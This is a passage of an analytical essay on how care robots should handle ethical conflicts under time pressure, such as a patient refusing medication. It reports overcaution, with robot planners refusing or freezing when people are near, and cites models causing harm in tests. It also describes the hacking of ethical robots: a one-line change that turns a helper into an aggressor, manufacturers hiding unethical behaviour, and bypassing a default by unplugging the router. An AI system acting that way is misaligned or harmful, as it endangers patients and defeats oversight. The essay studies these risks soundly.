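In this invented example, the pill is worth 6 and both multipliers are 2. Force would certainly get Patty to take the pill, reasoning with her would work 40 per cent of the time, and listening to her would work 20 per cent of the time. Force harms her by 3, reasoning adds 1 to her distress, and listening relieves it by 1.

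| Action | Expected value of the pill | Effect on Patty | Plain total | Adjusted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force | 6 | −3 | 3 | 6 − (3 × 2 × 2) = −6 |
| Reason with her | 2.4 | −1 | 1.4 | 2.4 − (1 × 2) = 0.4 |
| Listen | 1.2 | +1 | 2.2 | 1.2 + (1 × 2) = 3.2 |

SAM would use force if it went by the plain totals, but with the adjustments it listens. If missing the dose could kill Patty and the pill were worth 30, the adjusted totals would be 18 for force, 10 for reasoning and 8 for listening. SAM would then use force unless a prohibition ruled it out, and Wilson leaves open whether battery in pursuit of a goal is always impermissible. The designers would have to settle that question beforehand, and they should also add calling the nurse to the list of actions.

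Wilson names the four parts but doesn't specify when each should determine the decision. The fastest order would be to check the prohibitions, look for a norm, then look for an analogy, and simulate only if SAM found neither a norm nor an analogy. However, a misleading analogy would then keep SAM from simulating, for example if it matched a confused Patty to someone who was frightened but clear-headed. Simulating whenever the stakes are high would be safer, even if a norm or an analogy is available.

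The evidence for the design is weak. An earlier version of the model gave ratings that correlated highly with people's judgements about trolley problems, in which someone chooses between one death and five, but that is little evidence that the model can judge how to talk to a frightened patient. Wilson planned to test the empathy model separately and then run it on the robot, with advice from therapists, psychologists and people with Parkinson's disease.

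### Fast and slow parts in current robots

Many recent robots already divide their work between a fast part and a slow part. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (2025) described a vision-language model with "embodied reasoning", the ability to relate objects and spatial ideas to the real world. Its successor, *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), uses such a model as a planner and pairs it with an action model that controls the robot's body. When a user asks the robot to pack a suitcase for London, the planner checks the itinerary and the weather forecast and includes a rain jacket in the plan. The action model then generates the movements to pick up the jacket. On a set of long tasks, the action model alone made up to 44 per cent of the possible progress, while the pair often made nearly 80 per cent.

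The planner also varies how much reasoning it does, using few tokens to point at an object and more to answer a question about a video. Current robots therefore already match the amount of thought to the case, although DeepMind measured this on questions about objects and space, not ethics.

The difference in speed between the two parts can be very large. *LEASH* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites an NVIDIA report in which GPT-6 Astra, a general model from OpenAI, completed far more robot tasks than a specialised action model but took about 285 times as long per call. A slow answer may be out of date when it arrives. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports this problem from a test in which models had to judge, five times a second, whether a robot had finished its task. One remedy is to plan for the moment when the command will take effect. VLASH, a system listed in the survey *Towards Agentic Robots*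 (2026), does this by predicting the robot's state at that moment.

Another remedy is to think while acting. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes a planner that considers the next step while the robot carries out the current one, which avoids "stop-and-think" pauses. SAM could do the same by telling Patty that it can see she is upset, then working out what to do next as she replies. But the connection must also be fast enough. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, announced in November 2026, runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

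The safety tests for these robots mostly concern physical injury. In one, a model must identify the last moment in a video when someone could have prevented an accident, which is the end of the time budget. In an example from Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, the model places this moment 3.5 seconds into a video of someone about to get an electric shock. Robots will need this skill in ethical conflicts too, but it doesn't determine which of two duties matters more. Hansen and Xu also report that the newer planner stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near. That protects Patty from a collision, but if SAM stops because she is beside it, she still hasn't taken her pill.

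*Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a newer test that comes closer to ethical choice. It measures whether the planner refuses unsafe actions and asks a person to step in when it is uncertain. Even so, Google DeepMind's model card for the planner, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), forbids using it in safety-critical work such as healthcare, which would probably rule out giving Patty her medicine.

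Zhu and colleagues reverse the usual arrangement and put quick checks around a slow planner. They first let six leading AI models control robots in tasks with hidden hazards, and the models caused or risked harm in 9 to 77 per cent of runs. One dropped a phone into a bowl of water. The researchers initially tried a general model as the checker, but each check took about 20 seconds and a task needed ten or more, for a total of over three minutes. They replaced it with a decision model, which answers a fixed question with a score instead of writing text.

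This model checks the instruction, each proposed action, and operations such as opening the gripper or pouring. It allows anything that scores above a set threshold. A rejected instruction ends the task, but a rejected action goes back to the more capable planner, which has more room to reason and looks at the scene again. The quick check therefore determines when the robot needs more thought. The checks reduced harm for all six models and added little time. With four of the models, the harm rate on a physical robot fell to zero, although that test had only 13 tasks.

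Users can edit the safety policy behind the checks, so a care home could add a rule against pressuring someone in distress. But a single safety score doesn't show that two duties conflict. Suppose an action must score at least 0.7 to pass. Reminding Patty again scores 0.6 because it would upset her, and leaving her alone scores 0.6 because she would miss her dose. The check would reject both, leaving SAM as stuck as Scheutz's robot with its list of forbidden actions. Zhu and colleagues also found that some models became overly cautious when people were near a physical robot. Assistive robots nearly always have people nearby, so this overcaution would make them much less useful.

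### When a serious case looks ordinary

One objection to choosing a method for each case is that the choice itself takes time. In Levine and colleagues' experiment, models that chose a method still used fewer tokens than models that always bargained, even though their answers included the choice. In general, suppose a rule costs r, bargaining costs b, choosing costs k, and a share s of cases needs bargaining. Choosing is cheaper than always bargaining if

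k < (1 − s)(b − r)

With the earlier effort values of 0.5 and 2, and one case in five needing a bargain, choosing saves effort as long as it takes less than 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. A robot must also avoid endlessly deliberating about how to choose, which it can do by always starting with the same short check, as Zhu and colleagues' robot does.

A harder objection to answer is that a case may look ordinary when it isn't. In one of Zhu and colleagues' tasks, a person first asks the robot to move a pan onto a wooden board, then says "Put the pan in my hands." The second request sounds harmless, but the pan has been heating. The check on instructions includes the earlier requests, but the checks on actions cover only the robot's last five actions, so they could miss a danger that arose before then.

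Patty's tablets raise the same problem. If she has refused her pill ten times this month and always taken it after a second reminder, her eleventh refusal looks routine. But this time she has noticed that the pharmacy sent the wrong tablets. Under Levine and colleagues' prompt, SAM would apply a rule to any standard case, however high the stakes, so it would urge her to take the wrong medicine. The quick judgement and the quick rule both fail here because neither takes account of how the tablets look.

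A record of completed tasks does not prove that the ordinary cases were safe. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) cites tests in which robot control programs completed more than 90 per cent of their tabletop tasks but acted unsafely in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. If SAM counted a case as ordinary whenever similar cases had ended with the task completed, it would miss this unsafe behaviour.

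A defender of the approach can reply that the threshold for slow thinking should fall as the stakes rise. In the earlier example, bargaining was worthwhile if the chance that Patty was upset was above 30 per cent, because it could then add 5 to the product. If slow thinking could prevent a harm worth 150, the threshold would fall to 1 per cent, since 150 × 0.01 = 5 × 0.3. SAM should then look closely at almost every refusal of heart medicine and hardly any refusal of a vitamin. This seems better than requiring a case to be both unusual and serious, but a robot whose patients all take heart medicine would think slowly most of the time.

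SAM can reduce that burden by first asking Patty whether something is wrong with the tablets. The question takes a few seconds, and SAM may learn more from her answer than from a long simulation. SAM can also change methods partway through, starting with the ordinary reminder and switching to a slower method as soon as she says the tablets aren't hers.

Neither reply helps if Patty is too confused or too polite to mention the tablets. SAM could also review a random sample of ordinary-looking cases at night to estimate how often its quick judgement misses something. Kuipers recommends this kind of reflection after the act. But the review could find the pharmacy's mistake only if SAM had kept a picture of the tablets.

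## Leaving the ethical choice to people

On the fifth view, a robot should leave ethical conflicts to people. Its designers should make it safe and give it a cautious default action, and it should ask Patty or call someone when its duties conflict. A nurse who looked at Patty's tablets might notice the pharmacy's mistake straight away.

The ethicists van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role. A therapy dog in a care home is in a morally charged situation, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Its trainers make sure it is safe and reliable. People manage dangerous machines similarly, by putting guards on lawnmowers or keeping chainsaws out of nurseries. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also describe Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls and estimates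 from the caller's speech and breathing whether someone is having a heart attack. It gives the estimate to the operator, who decides what to do.

SAM's position is harder than Corti's, because Corti advises someone who is already on the phone, whereas SAM may be alone with Patty. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) collects separate replies to van Wynsberghe and Robbins. In one of them, Fabio Fossa argues that if a task needs moral judgement when a person does it, automating the whole task hands that judgement to the machine. He imagines a very weak patient of sound mind who decides to stop eating. A robot that kept feeding her without hurting her would be safe, but it would arguably wrong her. This shows that physical safety is not enough, but it doesn't show that the robot must decide for itself, because it could stop feeding her and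 call someone.

### Winfield's change of mind

Alan Winfield, who built the consequence engine, once thought that the benefits of robots making ethical choices far outweighed the risks (Winfield, 2016). By 2018 he was no longer sure, and he explained why in Robohub's *Why ethical robots might not be such a good idea after all*, which describes three risks. In the title of his 2025 talk, he said that "we probably shouldn't" make ethical robots.

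A dishonest manufacturer could add unethical behaviour to exploit vulnerable users, much as Volkswagen cheated in emissions tests. A user or technician could choose harmful settings, by mistake or on purpose. Winfield considers hacking the most serious risk, because an attacker who changed the ethical rules of a fleet of driverless cars could turn the cars into weapons.

He would prevent harmful settings by letting nobody adjust them. But then Patty could not tell SAM whether to call her son or the nurse, and the manufacturer would have made that choice for her. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, wants robots to adapt to each patient's values within preset limits, with safety always taking priority. That seems better for SAM.

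To guard against hacking, a robot could confirm its ethical rules with a secure server. In an early version of *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) would disable the robot if this check failed. In the published version, they would let it carry on without its ethical rules (Vanderelst and Winfield, 2018). Neither default suits SAM well. A dropped connection would end Patty's reminders under the first, and an attacker could remove SAM's ethical rules under the second by blocking the connection. Vanderelst and Winfield don't expect such measures to stop determined hackers, and they have "serious doubts" about ethical decision-making in safety-critical robots.

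In his 2025 talk, Winfield also said that there were "no real-world ethical robots" and that there probably wouldn't be any for some years. He was using the philosopher James Moor's distinction between explicit and implicit ethical agents. An explicit ethical agent can reason about ethics. An implicit one, such as the blunt plastic knife that comes with an airline meal, is merely designed to avoid bad outcomes. Winfield doesn't object to implicit ethical agents.

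His statement probably still held in late 2026. The organisers of FEAR (2026), a November workshop on formal ethical agents and robots, were inviting research on how to specify, implement and validate ethical reasoning. *Don’t fear, the machine ethicists are here* (Scallan, 2026) describes a community that had grown from about five people at the first workshop but could still meet as a small group.

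The answer depends partly on what counts as ethical reasoning. In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend explicit ethical agents but concede that the line between explicit and implicit ones can be unclear. Google DeepMind's newer robot planner is close to that line because it refuses unsafe actions and asks for help when uncertain. But refusing an unsafe action is different from weighing Patty's refusal against her health, and the company forbids using the planner in healthcare.

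### One line of code

Vanderelst and Winfield based their doubts on an experiment with two Nao robots, each 60 centimetres tall, in a small arena with two "buttons" marked on the floor, one correct and one wrong. The first robot stood in for a person who had to guess, and walked towards a button the researchers had selected. The second robot had the correct answer and could help.

About once a second, the helper worked out which button the proxy human was approaching and simulated five actions: doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing to either button. In the simulations, the proxy went wherever the helper pointed. The helper then used the steep safety curve from Vanderelst and Winfield's earlier work to score where each robot would end up, with the wrong button as the danger.

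A robot standing on the wrong button scores about 0.08, and one half a metre away scores about 0.92. Let q_h be the proxy human's score and q_e the helper's own. The researchers produced three different robots by changing only the line that combines these scores:

| Version | Value it maximises | Proxy heads for the correct button | Proxy heads for the wrong button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helper | q_h | Does nothing | Points to the correct button, and the proxy switches |
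| Competitor | q_e | Takes the correct button and blocks the proxy | Takes the correct button and lets the proxy go wrong |
| Aggressor | −q_h | Points to the wrong button, and the proxy switches | Does nothing |

The aggressor differs from the helper by a minus sign. Both need to predict where the proxy is going and how it will respond to pointing, so the work that made the helper useful also made the aggressor effective.

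Other compact decision procedures have the same weakness. If someone swapped "yes" and "no" in the first question of SAM's three-question tree, SAM would call the nurse about harmless delays and treat dangerous ones as routine. A robot that learns from cases would repeat its worst mistakes if someone reversed the verdicts. Even a robot that leaves ethical choices to people needs code to determine when to call them, and an attacker could delete that code.

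The experiment does not show that quick procedures are riskier than slow ones. A robot that deliberated for an hour would still have to rank its options, and a minus sign in that ranking would do the same damage. A short procedure also has the advantage that an inspector can read all of it and a manufacturer can check that nobody has changed it.

The experiment also did not test hacking. The researchers edited their own code, and they did not compare the result with an attack on a robot that had no ethical rules. They accept that hackers could attack a robot without ethical rules too, but think it would be much harder to turn into a weapon. This is plausible for a simple machine but less convincing for a robot that hands out medicine, since changing one number could double Patty's dose. Robots that plan with general AI models also already contain a good deal of information about people, which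 leaving out the ethical rules would not remove.

The proxy human was also unusually easy to mislead, because its program made it follow the other robot's pointing every time. Patty might stop trusting SAM after one bad suggestion, but a single bad suggestion about her medicine could be enough to harm her.

### What handing over requires

A handover works only if SAM can reach someone, ask a question that person can answer in time, and wait without doing harm.

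A robot has to hand over a decision early enough for a person to act on the problem. Patty's dose works until 8:30. If it takes five minutes to reach the nurse, two to explain the problem and three for the nurse to talk to Patty, SAM has to call by 8:20. If it keeps trying to solve the problem alone after that, the nurse won't have enough time.

The nurse may also be busy. Poulsen and the Andersons both cite a shortage of carers as a reason to build care robots, but a robot that constantly calls carers takes up their limited time. Suppose one nurse takes calls from 60 robots, and each robot makes three four-minute calls in a twelve-hour shift. The calls would fill all 720 minutes of her shift. With 30 robots, she would be on a call half the time, so about half the calls would have to wait if they came at random.

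SAM may have less to decide if it asks Patty first. If she understands what the pill is for and still doesn't want it, the choice is normally hers, and SAM may only need to record the refusal and tell the nurse later. This works only if SAM can tell whether she understands.

If SAM calls the nurse, it should say something like "Patty is frightened and says these aren't her usual tablets. The dose works until 8:30. Can you talk to her now?" The nurse can act on that, whereas an alert saying only that Patty has refused her medicine would leave the nurse to find out the rest. But SAM also influences the decision by choosing what to mention. If it left out the remark about the tablets, the nurse might tell it to remind Patty again.

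Some conflicts leave a robot no time to ask a person what to do. Ben Byford, another contributor to the reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, points out that people often can't react fast enough to take over from a machine. He cites research on self-driving cars that casts doubt on whether passengers will stay alert. A robot that sees Patty start to fall has to either try to catch her or let her fall before it can call anyone.

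### When the supervisor cannot be reached

Scheutz and Malle's example of the patient in severe pain is a hard test for this view. The robot needs only a yes or no from its supervisor about giving the drug, but it cannot reach the supervisor. Its default is to withhold the drug, which leaves the patient in pain.

Scheutz and Malle write the robot's two duties roughly like this, where O again marks an obligation:

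no permission → O(not give the drug)
patient in pain → O(give the drug)

Both conditions hold, so the robot ought to give the drug and ought not to. Scheutz and Malle describe software that first looks for a permitted alternative. The robot in the example has already offered to help the patient find a more comfortable position, and she has asked for the drug instead. If the software finds no alternative, it runs the robot's moral reasoning program, if there is one, to decide whether to break the rule. Otherwise the task fails. A robot that leaves ethics to people would have no such program, so the patient would have to wait until the connection came back.

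Better preparation could prevent much of this. The robot could have a backup mobile connection and a second person to call. A doctor could also authorise the painkiller in advance, up to a set dose, as doctors often do for hospital patients who may need it overnight. The robot would then have permission, so the duty to withhold the drug would not arise. People would still have made the choice, but by writing a rule in advance, so this solution uses part of the first of the five views.

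If nobody has made these arrangements, a lot depends on the assumption that the drug is harmless and that the robot knows this. The psychologist Bertram Malle gives a more worrying version in Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* (2015). A cancer patient begs for more morphine, and the supervising doctor is unavailable. Too much morphine can stop a person's breathing, and the robot may not know how much she has already had. It should probably withhold the drug and keep calling for help, even though this is hard on her.

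In the harmless version, a human carer might well give the painkiller. Scheutz and Malle think this would depend partly on how severe the pain was and whether the carer could justify breaking the rule afterwards. But if a robot did the same whenever it lost its connection, anyone who wanted the drugs could get them by unplugging the router. Withholding the painkiller can therefore be a defensible policy even when it is the wrong decision for this patient. Because the policy leaves her in pain, its designers have a strong duty to make failed calls rare.

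### Who answers for the default

Critics can reply that a default action is also a quick ethical rule. A robot that stops whenever its duties conflict puts caution above the help it was giving. The robot that fetches household objects does the same when it refuses. Torresen (2024), in a conference tutorial, counts deciding when to contact a human or stop as part of a system's own ethical decision-making. Malle calls safety features, such as an iron that switches itself off, the simplest form of machine morality. If they are right, a designer can decide how much ethics to include in SAM but can't leave it out entirely.

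Defenders can accept this and still see an important difference, because people chose the default and so can explain it, change it and take responsibility for it. Vanderelst and Winfield insist that responsibility must always lie with human beings, but they say this is equally true of robots with explicit ethical rules. The Andersons, whose robot follows a learned ethical principle, also want to blame the designers and builders when a machine behaves unethically. Responsibility alone is therefore no reason to prefer a default.

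A better reason is that people can more easily foresee what a robot with a fixed default will do. Winfield thinks an elderly person should be able to ask her care robot what it would do if she forgot her medicine. With a default, SAM could answer that it would remind her twice and then call the nurse. Patty could object to that calmly, long before she refused a pill. If SAM chose by simulation, its answer would depend on details nobody knew yet.

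Designers have to choose a default for each task, because no single action is always cautious. Stopping is usually harmless for a robot that gives reminders, but not for one that is halfway through lifting someone out of bed.

People also need a real chance to make the choices they are responsible for. If SAM doesn't call the nurse until 8:29, she has one minute to understand the problem and persuade a frightened woman to take a pill. The nurse may get the blame for a missed dose she could have done almost nothing to prevent.

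## What more thinking gains and what delay costs

A robot's decision can fail because it is wrong or because it comes too late. The five views differ partly over which failure to expect. People who want SAM to check rules or follow learned cases expect its first acceptable answer to be nearly as good as any later one, while those who want it to simulate, bargain or call the nurse expect the extra time to improve the answer enough to justify the delay.

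Let p(t) be the chance that the robot chooses well if it decides after t seconds, and h(t) the chance that acting after t seconds still helps. If a good choice in time is worth 1 and anything else is worth 0, then deciding after t seconds is worth

V(t) = p(t) × h(t)

The robot is equally accurate in the two invented cases below, but in the first someone is falling, and in the second Patty has refused her pill.

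| Thinking time | Chance of choosing well | Fall: chance of still helping | Fall: worth | Pill: chance of still helping | Pill: worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 1 s | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.90 |
| 3 s | 0.92 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.99 | 0.91 |

The quickest choice is best for the fall, even though it is wrong one time in five. For the pill, thinking longer is better, though the last two seconds add very little. In general, more thinking is worthwhile if it raises accuracy by a larger proportion than it lowers the chance of helping. Increasing the thinking time from 0.2 to 1 second raises accuracy by an eighth but lowers the chance of helping the falling person by about a quarter.

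A wrong action is often worse than a late one, which the formula doesn't account for. If a wrong action does w times as much harm as a right one does good, the worth becomes h(t) × [p(t) − w(1 − p(t))]. With w = 2, acting in the fall example is worth 0.38 after 0.2 seconds and 0.49 after 1 second, so the robot should wait until 1 second. Acting at either time is worth the same when w is about 1.1. A robot that might break a frail person's arm by grabbing it badly should therefore think longer than one that can only push a cushion under her.

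The same formula applies to calling the nurse. Suppose she would choose well 97 per cent of the time, but SAM needs ten minutes to reach her and explain. For a pill that works if taken by 8:30, a call at 8:05 has a value of about 0.97, higher than anything in the table. For a fall, the ten-minute delay reduces the call's value to zero.

### When to stop thinking

This trade-off is much older than current robots. Russell and Subramanian (1995) observe that perfectly rational agents can't exist outside trivial environments, because choosing an action takes computation and computation takes time. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald had already proposed a way for a program to decide whether a further step of reasoning is worth taking. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines their measure, the value of computation, as the expected improvement in the decision minus the cost of the computing.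 For a single step, this is

value of computation = (expected value of the best action after the step) − (value of the best action now) − (cost of the step)

If no further step has a positive value, the program should stop thinking and act. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies this rule to the reasoning of language models.

More thinking is useful only if it might change what the robot does. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (Horvitz, Cooper and Heckerman, 1989) applies this idea to a medical program. In its example, a 75-year-old woman in intensive care suddenly has trouble breathing. If her lungs are failing and nobody puts her on a ventilator, her heart may stop. If they aren't failing, the ventilator could mean a long hospital stay and a risk of pneumonia. The program should recommend the ventilator if the probability of lung failure is above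 a threshold, but calculating that probability exactly may take far too long, so the program gradually narrows the range in which the probability could lie.

Suppose the threshold is 30 per cent. If the program has narrowed the probability to between 60 and 90 per cent, further calculation can't change its advice, so it should recommend the ventilator at once. If the range is 20 to 50 per cent, more calculation might change the advice, and the program has to weigh that possibility against the growing danger to the patient. SAM could use the same test. If it would start by listening to Patty whatever the reason for her distress, it should start listening before it has worked out the reason.

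Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, calculated how long a program should think. In one of their models, the answer improves quickly at first and then more slowly, and delay has a steady cost:

u(t) = 1 − e^(−kt) − ct

Here k is how fast the answer improves and c is the loss from each second of delay. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to stop, t* = ln(k/c)/k. With k = 0.1 and c = 0.04, the program should think for 9.16 seconds. Doubling c to 0.08 reduces this to 2.23 seconds, about a quarter as long. If c reaches 0.1, the program should not think at all.

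Assuming that harm grows steadily with delay suits a patient who is slowly getting worse. It fits Patty's dose poorly, because the dose can wait until 8:30 without harm but is useless after that. Horvitz and Breese's method also works when harm grows in other ways, but the robot needs to know which pattern applies. It can look this up for a pill, while for a fall it has to estimate from a moving image how soon the person will hit the floor.

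A program can follow such a rule more easily if it always has a usable answer. An anytime algorithm works this way. Its answer improves the longer it runs, and it can stop whenever time runs out. *Using Anytime Algorithms in Intelligent Systems* (Zilberstein, 1996) surveys the problem of controlling systems built from several of these algorithms. Dennett's robot R1D1 did not work this way, so it had no usable answer when the bomb went off.

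### How much time there is

Physics sets some of the tightest time limits. A cup that slips from someone's hand one metre above the floor lands √(2/9.8) ≈ 0.45 seconds later. A person takes longer to fall. A rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, released at a lean of 10 degrees, reaches the ground in about one second, though this is only a rough guide because people bend their knees and grab at furniture. A robot also needs part of that second to move its arm, so the 70 per cent chance of helping after one second in the invented example was probably too high.

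A robot has more time to think during a conversation. According to research reviewed in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues, 2026), a computer that responds within about one second doesn't interrupt the user's train of thought. A pause of about four seconds can disrupt a dialogue, and after about ten seconds the user's attention drifts. These figures come from people using computers, and a frightened patient may tolerate less delay.

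In *The World Won't Wait*, Pan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how long current AI models take to choose an action in computer games. The table compares some of their results with these limits and with two timings from earlier sections.

| Event or system | Time |
|---|---|
| Enforcing the rehabilitation robot's SLEEC rules | 0.08 s |
| A cup falling one metre | 0.45 s |
| Jev, a decision model | 0.52 s |
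| A person falling (rough estimate) | 1 s |
| Longest pause that preserves the flow of thought | About 1 s |
| Negotiating between two users in a shopping centre | 1.0 to 1.6 s |
| Pause that can break the thread of a dialogue | About 4 s |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash, a language model built for speed | 7.7 s |
| Pause after which attention drifts | About 10 s |
| GPT-6.1-sol, a reasoning model | 19 s |
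| Time left for Patty's dose at 8:05 (invented) | 25 min |

The models read text descriptions of the games, so a robot would need extra time to interpret camera images and to move. The time for the SLEEC rules also excludes the time needed to recognise what the patient is doing. The differences are still large enough to support some conclusions. During a fall, a robot has time to check rules or consult a decision model, but not a reasoning model. GPT-6.1-sol is also too slow to answer Patty when she says she is frightened, but SAM could consult it more than 70 times before her dose expired.

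*On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that a machine has to be reasonably fast to count as moral at all. Its example is a bus carrying twenty schoolchildren, with less than a second to choose a path. This seems right for the bus, but the speed needed depends on the task. A slow model might drive badly but still give good advice on how to bring up the pills tomorrow.

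### Thinking while the world moves on

Most tests of AI models pause while the model generates its response. Pan and colleagues built a benchmark of 180 tasks from six kinds of game, including Mario, Snake and Tetris. The games can either pause during each response or keep running. In a running game, the last command stays in force until the next one arrives, so Mario keeps walking towards an enemy while the model computes whether to jump.

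When the games paused, GPT-6.1-sol did better than Jev in five of the six. When they kept running, its choices arrived too late to be useful, and it averaged 1.51 points out of 100, compared with 13.51 for Jev.

Speed did not guarantee good play either. All ten decision models answered in under a second on average, and the best scored only 16.62. Even an answer in under a second could come too late. In one game of Snake, turning left was safe when the model received the state of the board, but its answer took 0.82 seconds and the snake moved every 0.67 seconds. The snake had moved one square further by the time it turned, and it hit an obstacle. In the formula, p(t) can fall while the robot is thinking, because the situation may change and make its choice wrong.

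In *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025) varied difficulty and time pressure separately in three games. They measured time by the number of tokens a model could write before the game moved on. If the model had not decided by then, the game used a default action, such as standing still or continuing in the same direction. Scores ran from 0 to 1.

| Agent | Easy to hard tasks | Low to high time pressure |
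|---|---|---|
| Answers quickly at every step | 0.89 → 0.15 | Roughly constant |
| Plans at length | Not averaged here | 0.92 → 0.05 |
| Does both at once | 0.88 → 0.50 | 0.90 → 0.58 |

The third agent runs two models at the same time. One plans without interruption, while the other reads the unfinished plan and acts on it before each deadline. This reduces the trade-off because the robot can act before it finishes planning. For example, it could start moving towards someone who is falling and work out on the way where to hold her. This works only if the first movement leaves the better options open.

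Wen and colleagues also cut off a reasoning model, DeepSeek R1, at the deadline. It scored 0.01, while a model that did not reason at length scored 0.39. R1 had usually not reached an action when its time ran out, so the game used the default. R1 was therefore not an anytime algorithm, and a designer who put a time limit on a similar planner would often get the default action instead of a slightly worse decision.

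Part of the problem may be training. *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (2026) points out that language-model agents learn in environments that wait for them, such as coding and mathematics, and proposes training them in environments that don't. This might make delay considerably less harmful, so the current figures may change.

Another solution is to do the slow thinking between attempts. Pan and colleagues had GPT-6.1-sol study Jev's failures, test corrections in paused games and write short instructions for Jev to follow next time. After two rounds, Jev's average score in the running games rose from 13.51 to 24.19, with no help from the slower model during play. This resembles Kuipers's proposal that robots respond quickly and reflect afterwards, and is better evidence for it than he had in 2018.

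In a one-round comparison, Jev improved only when both teacher and student practiced. It scored 19.35 with practice and 13.08, no better than before, when the teacher wrote instructions from the failures alone. The researchers also tested each set of instructions on separate tasks and discarded those that didn't raise the score. Practice and testing would both be harder for SAM because it can't replay Patty's refusal with a different answer, and a conversation with Patty, unlike a game, doesn't produce a score.

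### People under time pressure

If hurrying made people's moral judgements worse, that would be a reason to distrust quick decisions by robots too. In *Time and moral judgment*, Suter and Hertwig (2011) tested whether hurrying changes them at all. They gave students dilemmas that typically set one person's rights against the good of a larger number, such as whether to throw someone out of an overcrowded lifeboat to keep it afloat. In the first experiment, 33 students had at most eight seconds to answer, and 34 had to wait three minutes before answering. In the second, 40 students answered as quickly and intuitively as possible, and 40 took as long as they liked.

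The table shows the share of answers that rejected the proposed action.

| Type of dilemma | Eight-second limit | Three-minute wait | Told to be quick | Told to take their time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal harm as a means to an end | 52% | 31% | 50% | 32% |
| Personal harm as a side effect | 21% | 26% | 22% | 26% |
| Impersonal | 42% | 35% | 41% | 39% |

Only the differences in the top row were statistically significant. They fit a theory by the psychologist Joshua Greene and colleagues that people react quickly and emotionally against harming someone and need time to override that reaction by counting lives.

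Forcing a pill into Patty's mouth would also be personal harm as a means to an end, so hurried people might reject it more often than people with time to think. Haste seems to have made the students stricter about harming people, which many would consider an advantage in a carer. The results can't show whether more time to think made the students' answers more or less accurate, because that depends on whether it is right to throw the passenger overboard.

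The experiments also provide little evidence about decisions made within seconds. Students read each dilemma for about 27 seconds before the clock started, so even the hurried ones had plenty of time to form a view. In an extra condition, 34 students spent three minutes on a distraction and then answered intuitively. They rejected the harmful actions 31 per cent of the time, the same rate as students who had deliberated. Suter and Hertwig suggest that unconscious thought can also control the first reaction, which would mean that time matters even without deliberate reasoning.

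Later evidence is mixed. *Emotion and deliberative reasoning in moral judgment* also reports that people with limited time made fewer choices for the greater good. But they decided faster when a dilemma involved more violations of moral rules, which Greene's theory did not predict. Experiments with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States found no effect of time pressure on trolley dilemmas or on giving to charity. Hurrying probably changes moral judgements only in some kinds of dilemma, if at all.

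Research on cooperation supports similar caution. In 2012, David Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported that people playing an economic game gave more to a common project when they had to decide quickly. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 new experiments, whose designs the researchers had registered in advance, and concluded that time pressure probably had no effect on cooperation. It reached this conclusion even though, among participants who kept to the time limits, quick deciders gave 10.37 percentage points more than slow ones, compared with 15.31 points in the original study.

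The difference probably came from leaving out people who missed the deadline, which removes slow deciders from the hurried group but not from the other. If slow deciders tend to give less, the hurried group will look more generous even if hurrying changes nobody's decision.

Someone studying a robot's records could make the same mistake. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (2018) found that people answered dilemmas about a swerving car faster when the trade-off was clear. A robot that spends more time on hard cases will show a similar pattern. Suppose SAM decides 80 easy refusals in a second each and gets 95 per cent of them right, then thinks for a minute about each of 20 hard ones and gets 60 per cent right. Its quick decisions look much better, although the extra thinking may have improved every slow one.

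### How quick and slow decisions look

Patty will also judge SAM by how long it takes to answer. Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012), in *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, asked 119 people about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. One decided quickly, and the other deliberated for a long time. Participants judged the quick man more harshly than the slow one when both kept the money, and more favourably when both handed in the wallets.

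In a second experiment, 553 students read about a mother whose wealthy employer offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt her son. She suspects his motives. Students condemned her more for accepting after three seconds than after three days. They also thought slightly better of her for refusing quickly, but this difference was not statistically significant. In both experiments, people took speed as a sign of certainty, and in the second they took certainty as a sign of unmixed motives.

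This suggests that SAM should reject some actions without hesitation. If a relative asked it to frighten Patty into taking her pill, a long pause before refusing might make SAM seem tempted. But these experiments studied people, and a robot's pause may only mean that its connection is slow.

People interpret delays by machines differently from delays by humans. In *Slow response times undermine trust in algorithmic (but not human) predictions*, Efendić, van de Calseyde and Evans (2020) asked 1,928 participants across seven studies to rate forecasts, such as how well a student would do at university. Participants rated slow forecasts as more accurate than quick ones when they came from a person, but less accurate when they came from an algorithm. This seems to be because people think forecasting is hard for humans and easy for algorithms, so they credit only the human's effort. Speed had a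 small effect on ratings of the algorithm in the first two studies.

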